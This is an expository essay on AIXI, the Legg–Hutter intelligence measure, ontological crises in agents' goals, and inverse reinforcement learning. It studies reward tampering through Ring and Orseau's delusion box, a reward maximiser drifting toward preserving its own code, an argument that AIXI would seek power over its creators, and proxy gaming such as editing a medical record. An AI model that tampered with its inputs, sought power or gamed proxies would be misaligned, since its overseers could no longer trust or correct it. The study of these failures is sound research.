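Suppose an agent has two buttons and two candidate environments. The left button always pays 55p in both. The right button always pays £1 in the generous environment, but in the stingy one it pays £1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the stingy environment and 4 bits for the generous one. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/16, or 2/3 and 1/3 once scaled to sum to 1.

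At first, the chance that the right button pays is

2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2

so pressing it is worth 50p. An agent with a single press should choose the left button.

With two presses, the agent can use the first to learn something. If it tries the right button and gets £1, Bayes' rule gives

P(generous | paid) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3

The chance of a second payment is now 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1 = 3/4, so the agent should press the right button again. If the first press pays nothing, the environment must be the mean one, and the agent should go back to the left button. Trying the right button first is therefore worth

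50p + 1/2 × 75p + 1/2 × 55p = 115p

compared with 110p for pressing the left button twice. The agent explores because the information is worth more than the 5p it costs, and the designer doesn't have to add a separate rule telling it to explore.

### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turn the same sum into a score. Their informal definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formal version is

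Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the policy π, and E is the set of computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The other symbols mean the same as before. AIXI has the highest possible Υ because Υ is the quantity it maximises.

If we halve the payments in the button example to keep the total within 1, the exploring policy scores 0.575 and the cautious one 0.55. The exploring policy does better on average, but in the mean environment it would earn only 72.5p, while the cautious policy would earn 110p. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee success in the agent's actual environment.

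Legg and Hutter limit total reward instead of discounting it. They point out that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 looks only about 20 steps ahead, and that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Under their limit, each environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much early and late success count. Someone who wants an agent for a particular task still has to choose that schedule, just as someone who wants an agent to survive has to choose the date it should survive until.

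Legg and Hutter estimate how several agents would compare. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that merely recorded which actions had led to reward after each observation would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a person would do, since much of the human brain specialises in processing human senses.

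### Who supplies the goal?

Hutter claims that his theory formally solves "the problem of unknown goal and environment". He means that it gives a rigorous mathematical definition that picks out a unique answer, not that he has a working program. His solution for the goal is less complete than his solution for the environment.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent with a built-in goal could have only that one, and explaining a new goal in words would require the agent to understand language. They give the agent a signal that indicates how good its current situation is, much as a trainer gives treats to a dog. Whatever causes the signal is part of the environment, so the unknown goal becomes another unknown fact about the environment. Two candidate environments can produce identical observations and differ only in which actions they reward, and AIXI learns which is the true one in the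 same way it learns everything else.

This helps the agent but not its designer, because someone still has to make the reward rise and fall at the right moments. For chess, that takes a few lines of code. A reward for driving would have to weigh lateness against danger on every stretch of road, and Knox and colleagues found that function hard to write. If the goal is to be useful to people, a person might have to watch the agent and enter every score, and some of those scores would be mistaken. Wyeth and Hutter also cite an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

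### Utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter remove the reward signal and let the designer choose a utility function u over whole histories of actions and observations. The agent becomes

π* = argmax_π Σ_{ν∈M} 2^(−K(ν)) × E[u(h) | π, ν]

where E[u(h) | π, ν] is the expected utility of the history h that policy π produces in environment ν. AIXI's sum of discounted rewards is one choice of u. Another produces Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprising observations and so explore for the sake of it.

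An optimal policy exists whenever u is continuous. Continuity means that the longer a history gets, the less its continuation can change its utility. The goal of delivering exactly one parcel, at any time, isn't continuous, because after a million steps without a delivery the utility could still be 0 or 1. Giving the robot a deadline fixes this, because nothing after the deadline can change the result.

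With a suitable u, nobody has to give the agent rewards, but the designer has to score every possible sequence of sensor readings. A parking robot receives camera images, so the designer needs a rule that recognises a properly parked car from the images alone and keeps working if the agent's way of describing the world changes. A photograph of a parked car taped over the lens could get the highest score. The designer must also score histories that end early, for the reasons given in the discussion of death. Wyeth and Hutter have greatly widened the range of goals that AIXI can have, but finding the right function for driving or helping people is as hard as before.

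### An agent that no computer can run

AIXI can't run on any computer because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Hutter describes a computable version that considers programs of up to l bits and allows each a computation time of t per cycle, so the total time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. For l = 1,000, which is about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹. Although this factor is constant, as Hutter notes, no computer could ever do that much work.

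AIXI is therefore more useful as a standard for judging practical agents than as a design for one. Such a standard needn't be computable, but it shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so two agents with the same goal and the same evidence can act differently if they differ only in their programming language. If another reference machine needed 3 bits for the generous environment and 4 for the mean one, the right button would start with a 3/4 chance of paying, and the agent would press it even with only one press left. If the generous environment needed 14 bits and the mean one 3, the generous one would have 1/2,048 of the other's weight, and trying the right button would be worthwhile only for an agent that expected to make about 1,800 presses.

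For pure prediction, the choice of language matters much less. Changing the language adds at most a constant to any program's length, the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and it also changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Someone predicting a sequence sees the next item whatever they guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad initial weighting can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the weighting.

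*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing, if it expects even a little reward from it. The prior includes an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever once the agent deviates. This environment gets 100 times the weight of the usual mixture. While the agent follows the policy, both fit its observations equally well, so their relative weights never change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

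Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent has to predict a sequence of bits, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior sticks to that policy and scores 1/3 on average, while guessing at random would score 1/2.

The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. A version of AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Hutter had also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every policy, because for any rival there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

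Allowing only languages with short translations to and from an ordinary one may not exclude these contrived machines. In the example above, an ordinary program needs just 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the policy, but "do nothing" is a short description. Measuring the translations also requires an ordinary machine to start from, and Leike and Hutter report that an attempt to define a natural one mathematically failed. Nobody is likely to choose a dogmatic machine by accident, but the button example suggests that even reasonable-looking machines could lead to quite different behaviour when the agent has little time to learn.

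### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

An agent could overcome a bad prior by exploring more than AIXI does. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that does this. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value eventually shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine it uses. However, to achieve this it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

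The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit it cannot escape still meets the guarantee, since nothing it could do now would be better.

However intelligent an agent is, it can't guarantee maximum utility in an environment it does not know. Suppose that in one environment the left-hand door leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the right-hand door to 0 for ever, and in another the rewards are swapped. An agent that has to choose before it can tell which environment it is in can't do well in both. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the stranger shoots them. Legg and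 Hutter maintain that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

That seems right as an account of intelligence, but it is little help to the designer of a car, who can't let the car learn about cliffs by driving over them. The designer has to give the car some knowledge of cliffs in advance, through its training data or a simulator, and a preference for short programs can't replace that knowledge.

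### Small worlds

AIXI chooses a policy for its whole life before it observes anything. The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to personal probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), thought it ridiculous to plan a human life this way because nobody could do it. People instead isolate a simplified problem, which he called a small world. His best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

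| Action | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The cook needs only a probability that the egg is rotten and a utility for each result. But the table leaves out a guest with an egg allergy, a power cut and anything else that could affect dinner. Savage wanted the choice in this small world to match the one the cook would make with every detail included, but he found it hard to say how to pick a small world that ensures this.

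The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Savage's theory applies only to small worlds, where people can consider in advance every piece of evidence they might receive and adjust their beliefs until they would be happy with all the conclusions. When they later use Bayes' rule, they are just carrying out what they have already decided. In a large world, new evidence may show that the table was wrong, and people then have no good reason to stay consistent with it.

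Adding a column for "something else" doesn't help much. The cook might give it a probability of 1%, but can't say what breaking the egg into the bowl would lead to in that case, so that box has no definite utility.

Economists have developed theories of unawareness for people who discover possibilities they had never considered. In one, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's (2013) reverse Bayesianism, a discovery leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose the cook thought the egg was 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be rotten, then realises that someone may have hard-boiled it. If the cook gives this a probability of 10%, the others fall to 81% and 9%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. The theory determines that ratio, but the cook has to decide how likely a hard-boiled egg is and how much it would spoil the meal. The cook therefore has to extend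 the utility function to cover each new possibility, which Bayes' rule can't do.

### Does the universal prior cover everything?

Hutter's theory deals well with part of this problem. AIXI doesn't need hard-boiled eggs to be listed in advance as a possibility, because its possibilities are sequences of sensor readings. If there are finitely many possible readings at each step, the list of sequences is complete, and anything new will appear as one of them. If the sequence follows any computable rule, an ideal predictor will make only finitely many wrong predictions, at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

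The reply assumes that some program can simulate the world, or at least calculate its probabilities. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, connects this assumption with Konrad Zuse's thesis that a computer generates the universe. Legg and Hutter claim only that there is no evidence against computable physics. Coin tosses are compatible with the assumption, because a program can calculate their probabilities without predicting each result.

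A complete list of sensor readings doesn't include their utilities. An AIXI agent cooking an egg might predict perfectly that it will be hard-boiled and still need someone to specify how bad that is. AIXI's list of possible worlds is also incomplete. Each candidate world is a program, and AIXI isn't computable, so no candidate can include a complete description of the agent itself or of another agent like it.

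### When the world is bigger than the agent

Any agent that people can build has limited capacity. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many problems the world is much larger than the agent, so the agent has to rely on approximations. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues explain in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that a small agent can't store all the information in a much bigger world.

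Faster computers may not change this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's argument that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to model. It contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis, that large models trained in different ways converge on a common representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds might cope with the real one immediately. Sutton and Javed expect otherwise and, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

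*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the world and shows that the limit needn't come from any particular shortage of memory. One of its example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any program, so an agent can be a pattern of cells within it, and the world is bigger than that pattern however large it grows.

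They also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but this result depends on the objective they give it, which they call interactivity. An agent scores highly on interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past, and it can keep that up only by continuing to learn. For other goals, stopping may do no harm. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at 20°C for years in a very big world without learning anything.

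In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think researchers should pay more attention to agents that never finish learning. Much of the field assumes that an agent will find a solution and can then stop, as a backgammon program might after enough games. They ask how to measure an agent's progress if there is no final solution to find. A utility function could still rank the results of two learners, but it wouldn't show how close either had come to the best possible behaviour.

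### Uncertainty without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can quantify from uncertainty that they can't. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the standard mathematics of machine learning leaves out this uncertainty. For example, in early 2025 they thought it too ambitious to expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to drive in Britain without further training, although American tourists regularly drive there. They also point to invasive species, which can thrive in places very unlike the ones they evolved in, even though evolution works without an explicit theory or mathematical gradient.

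The driving example shows that trained systems can be brittle, but it is a poor example of Knightian uncertainty, because it is well known that the British drive on the left and a designer could easily list it in advance. Evolution is a better example, but it achieves its robustness by trying out huge numbers of variants, most of which leave no descendants. A species can survive those losses, but a car company can't put a thousand designs on the road to find out which ones are safe. Lehman and colleagues look for ways to build evolution's mechanisms into algorithms, and in a simulator, at least, the failures would do little harm.

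A less drastic response is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. In the button example, an agent might judge only that the probability of the generous environment is between 0.2 and 0.6. The right button is then worth between 40p and 70p, and the left one 55p. Expected utility no longer determines which button is better, so the agent needs a further rule. One common rule is to choose the action whose worst expected value is highest, which here is the left button.

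Hutter's theory already allows imprecise probabilities, if the probability missing from his mixture represents ignorance instead of death. Wyeth and Hutter find that assuming the worst continuation has some mathematical advantages under this interpretation, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

Pessimism can also stop an agent from learning. With two presses, the agent that used a single probability of 1/3 tried the right button first. The agent that uses the range from 0.2 to 0.6 and the worst-case rule presses the left button twice, because trying the right button first is worth only 98p if the probability is 0.2, so it never finds out whether the right button is generous.

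Widening the range of probabilities doesn't add new environments. Suppose the right button might instead give a fatal electric shock. Even a range from 0 to 1 for the generous environment leaves this out, since it only divides the probability between the original two environments. If the designer adds the shock and claims complete ignorance about its probability, an agent following the worst-case rule will never press the right button. But the left button might give a shock too, and so might pressing nothing. If the agent is equally ignorant about all of them, every action has the same worst case and the agent can't use the rule to choose between them. The designer therefore has to use knowledge of real buttons to decide which of these dangers the agent should take seriously.

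## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?

A utility function can only score things that appear in the agent's description of the world. Suppose an engineer in 1900 builds a machine to keep a room at 20°C and defines temperature by how fast the atoms in the room move. If the machine later learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, or at least none with definite positions and speeds. The utility function still refers to atoms, so the machine can't use it to score anything in the new model.

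*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a similar example and calls the result an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. The crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. Designers could prevent this by keeping the ontology fixed, but then the agent could never improve on the designers' understanding of the world.

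### Carrying utilities from an old model to a new one

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability, and each state makes some sensor readings more likely than others. He looks for a map φ that translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state n is then the average utility of the old states o that it translates into:

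U_new(n) = Σₒ φ(o | n) × U_old(o)

To find φ, he also needs a map in the opposite direction, and he chooses the pair of maps that makes the two models match as closely as possible. If you translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, you should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings after translation.

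Suppose a robot's old model of its kettle has two states, cold water (worth 0) and hot water (worth 1). Heating makes the water hot and cooling makes it cold. The robot's only sensor is a light that is off for cold water and on for hot. The robot then discovers a state in between, lukewarm, in which the light flickers and is on half the time. In the new model, heating takes cold water to lukewarm and lukewarm water to hot, and cooling does the reverse.

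Cold translates into cold, and hot into hot. If lukewarm translates into hot with probability p and into cold with probability 1 − p, the old model predicts that the light will be on with probability p. The readings therefore match best when p is ½. Heating and cooling mirror each other, so they give no reason to favour hot or cold. Lukewarm water is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

If the light stays off in lukewarm water, the best translation is cold and the water is worth 0, but if the light stays on, the best translation is hot and the water is worth 1. Its value therefore depends on the temperature at which the manufacturer set the light to come on, regardless of what the owner wanted the water for. Someone making tea has little use for lukewarm water, while someone bathing a baby would prefer it to hot or cold. De Blanc's method can't value lukewarm water above hot water for the bath, because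 an average of 0 and 1 is never more than 1.

In his own test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. A computer search from random starting points found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The best of ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

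The split does no harm here because both of the old middle cells were worth 0. In another problem, a search that stopped at a worse solution could give the agent a different goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

### What does a reward of 7 mean?

An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on its observations, because its possible sensor readings stay the same whatever it comes to believe about physics. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal, and learning quantum mechanics would not change the value it assigns to a reward of 7.

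Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. They compare rewards to the syntax of a sentence, and the preference between policies that the rewards express to its meaning. A robot that gets 7 for each delivery and 0 otherwise has the same goal as one that gets 70 and 0, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

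Abel and Ho base this on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences don't fix the zero or the unit of a utility scale, and they say the same argument applies to rewards. But the zero can matter when the agent can die. Subtracting 3 from every reward made Wyeth and Hutter's cautious agent choose the policy that risked death, because death still counted as 0. So the meaning of a 7 depends on more than the gaps between rewards. If an ordinary step gives a reward of 8, then 7 is worse than usual but still better than being switched off, which counts as 0.

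A goal also can't consist only of a ranking of policies, because the ranking should change when the agent learns something. The kettle robot wants hot water as much as before, but under its new model it has to heat cold water twice, which it had no reason to do under the old one. Abel and Ho themselves regard this flexibility as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, and mention experiments in which the water in a maze moves and a rat with a goal stops going to the old place. Any statement of what the rat or the robot still wants has to describe an outcome in terms of some ontology.

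### An agent that tampers with its own inputs

Scoring observations has a worse problem, as in the example of the photograph taped over the parking robot's camera. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a general version of this problem, in which an ideal agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its sensor readings with anything it likes.

An agent that maximises reward can set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects to earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

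P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent earns 0.5 on average by doing the real task, it will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.9, it must be more than 91% sure. Doing well at the real task delays the tampering but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can explore until it is almost certain.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will also use the box. An agent that recognises its goal from its observations can use the box to show itself those observations. An agent that gets its utility from predicting its inputs correctly can use it to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, since the box can show the agent only what the agent put there. Ring and Orseau do not give complete proofs of these claims. A knowledge-seeking agent is also of limited use to a designer who wants parcels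 delivered.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reward maximiser with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent that wants only to preserve its own code. Once its reward is permanently 1, it can lose only the program that collects the reward. An agent built to maximise a reward for driving could in this way end up pursuing survival.

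### Scoring the learned model

People can care about things they aren't observing. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and watching a film doesn't affect this, because he knows that the film isn't evidence about the dogs. He proposes that an agent should first learn a model q of its environment from its actions and observations, and then score the hidden states that it infers:

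u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, as before, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states.

In one of his examples, the agent's sensor shows the position of a switch that resets to a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides its sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it has no reason to delude itself.

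Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. In both, the agent leaves its sensors alone because it needs the information they provide. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world wouldn't need to keep observing it. The method also depends on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

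A designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. In chess this is easy, because the designer can program the model in advance. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions and photographs, to match with structures in its model. For example, the utility could be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. He admits that the specifications "may fail to match anything in the learned model", in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match could be worse, because the designer might not notice it. If the specification matched John Smith's medical record instead of his body, the agent could maximise its utility by editing the record.

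### Pointing at carbon

Health is vague, so researchers have looked at a goal that seems definite. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on an AI alignment website, describes an agent whose goal is to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. It defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and utility as roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

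The tutorial *ontology identification* explains why this isn't enough. The programmer has to find carbon in the agent's model, which may be an unreadable mass of numbers. They could show the agent graphite and diamonds and see which numbers change. But if the agent then reorganises its model to save computing time, the programmer has to start again.

A readable model doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model each atom is a token with a type number, carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts type-6 tokens linked to exactly four others. Experiments then reveal that atoms have parts. If the agent can consider nuclear models, its function finds no type-6 tokens in them and gives them all a utility of 0. Even if it is 99.99% sure of nuclear physics, the expected utility of an action is

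0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × (diamond expected if atoms are indivisible)

A theory that gives zero utility to every action doesn't affect the agent's choice, so the agent acts as if it were certain of the other theory, which it has almost ruled out. If the designers allow only models made of indivisible atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence may be a giant computer, made of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation.

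The obvious repair is to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. The agent must still decide whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, a difference the old model couldn't represent. The choice matters little for diamonds, but the tutorial compares it to deciding whether chimpanzees count as people. Someone who had met only humans and rocks would never have needed to decide that. Neuroscience can describe a chimpanzee's brain in detail without settling how much the chimpanzee's interests matter. The agent could ask its programmers, but its definition of "programmer" might need the same kind of repair.

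The tutorial calls its example unrealistic, and designers today would include nuclear physics from the start. But they still couldn't be sure that physics won't need further revision.

### The pointers problem

People's own goals also refer to things in their model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's feelings, and hardly at all about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care how those things really are. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope the friend is happy, and being tricked into believing it wouldn't satisfy that hope.

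This causes trouble for a machine that tries to help people by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. They will rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the news, but they may miss a genocide that the pictures don't show. The machine could then conclude that they want genocides kept out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but that works only if they can predict what those actions will do.

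The central difficulty Wentworth identifies is that the machine needs a model of the world in which to evaluate what people want. If it uses their model, it inherits their mistakes, but its own more accurate model may not contain the things they care about. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The machine can't please ghosts that don't exist, but ignoring the wish may also be wrong, because a person who stopped believing in ghosts might still want to honour the dead. How to revise the wish depends on what the person values, which the machine can't learn from a better theory of physics.

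Many concepts, unlike ghosts, correspond to real patterns in the world. Wentworth expects that even an alien would recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict what other trees are like.

### Concepts that survive translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions that guarantee a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. For example, in a gas at a steady, uniform temperature, either of two distant parts is enough to determine the temperature (redundancy). Once the temperature is known, neither part gives any further information about the other (mediation). Any other model that makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains what they have in common must contain enough information to work out the temperature.

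This is because whatever both parts reveal is shared information, and the other model has to account for all of it. The other model may not contain a concept that lacks this redundancy. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, then 1,000 more times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, either batch shows whether it favours heads, so any model that explains the connection between the batches will contain that fact. Neither batch reveals the exact bias, so another model might explain the connection without containing it.

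This partly solves the problem of the machine that was supposed to keep a room at 20°C. Atoms may disappear from the new model, but classical and quantum physics make nearly the same predictions about air at room temperature, so the new model should still include temperature. The theorem doesn't help when the models disagree about the relevant observations. In De Blanc's corridors, for example, the agent's old model predicts that it can walk from one end to the other in three steps, and the new model predicts four.

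Wentworth and Lorell cite signs that concepts often converge in practice. Children learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks appear to represent many human concepts, and engineers can successfully merge networks. But their own result is a theorem and doesn't measure how well any trained system's concepts hold up as it learns. They also note that for some sets of observations, no concept meets both conditions. Redundancy looks especially doubtful for some of the things people care about most. Any part of the air in a room gives evidence of the room's temperature, but people at home may have no evidence of whether a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy.

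## Can the objective be learned from people instead of written down?

Most people who drive well couldn't write a reward function for driving, but their driving reveals a lot about one. A driver who slows down outside a school and speeds up after it shows something about how they weigh time against danger. Researchers have tried to infer objectives from people's behaviour, their imperfect attempts to write a reward function, and their answers to carefully chosen questions.

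### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual process of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why a designer might want the reward instead of a copy of the behaviour. The machine may have to do better than the person it watches, or work in a new environment. For example, a machine that copied a British driver's steering would drive on the wrong side of the road in France, even though the driver's priorities would still make sense there.

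The calculation needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best action. The program then looks for the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most probable.

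Suppose someone chooses tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the other. The ratio of the two probabilities is 9, so β times the difference in utility is ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, tea's utility is 2.2 higher than coffee's, and if β is 10, it is 0.22 higher. The data are equally consistent with a careless person who strongly prefers tea and a careful person who slightly prefers it.

Since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, this would be harmless if people took equal care over everything. But someone may order breakfast without much thought and then compare train fares to the penny. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this problem by having the robot ask for extra demonstrations that focus on whatever the person seemed to neglect. The method assumes a high β for the features the person has just been asked to think about, a low β for the rest, and the same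 reward throughout.

People's mistakes can also be informative. Someone who chose tea every morning would show only that they like it better than coffee, whereas occasionally choosing coffee would show how close the two are. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that a robot can learn more about the reward from people if it models their errors correctly, but that wrongly assuming they are rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

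### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose the tea drinker now always takes tea if there is any, coffee if there is no tea, and water only if there is neither. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | Utility of tea, coffee and water | How the person chooses | What a helpful robot should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2, 1, 0 | Takes the best available | Tea |
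| Perverse | −2, −1, 0 | Takes the worst available | Water |
| Habit | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule | It makes no difference |

All three explanations predict the same choices, even on a morning when the café has run out of tea, so watching for longer can't show which is right. Yet they imply quite different instructions for a helper. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the observer may assume any connection between the two. They call this connection the planner, which includes all of a person's rationality and biases. They also cite a theorem that whatever policy a machine adopts without knowing the reward, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

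Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as Hutter's universal prior does for environments, doesn't identify the person's reward. Given the shortest program that produces the behaviour from a planner and a reward, a few extra instructions are enough to run it, record the behaviour as a fixed habit and set the reward to zero. The habit explanation is therefore always among the simplest, at least in any reasonable programming language.

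The perverse explanation adds only two minus signs to the rational one, one on the reward and one in the planner. If they add 2 bits to the program, the universal prior gives the perverse explanation a quarter of the weight of the rational one. If these were the only two candidates, the robot would assign a one-in-five chance to its owner wanting the opposite of everything they seemed to want. No later observation would change those odds, because both explanations always predict the same behavior.

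Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the strength of this effect separately for chocolate and for wine. This argument is weaker than the proofs, because a brain is complicated and the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour may be long too. That program might even contain the explanation people would accept. The problem of the minus signs remains either way.

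They conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people want or how rational people are that don't come from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### How much must the machine assume?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a machine could learn people's biases given a few modest assumptions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that attributed the behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could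 write it again.

Shah and colleagues had the program learn the person's planner from data instead of telling it which bias to expect. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program knows the true reward in some of the tasks.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of the agents planned perfectly, some saw only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation or took long detours to avoid it, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. The program inferred a reward from their behaviour, and the researchers measured how much true reward an agent could earn by pursuing the inferred one.

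| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the program began by assuming the demonstrator was good at the task. Without that assumption, the learned reward was almost useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests.

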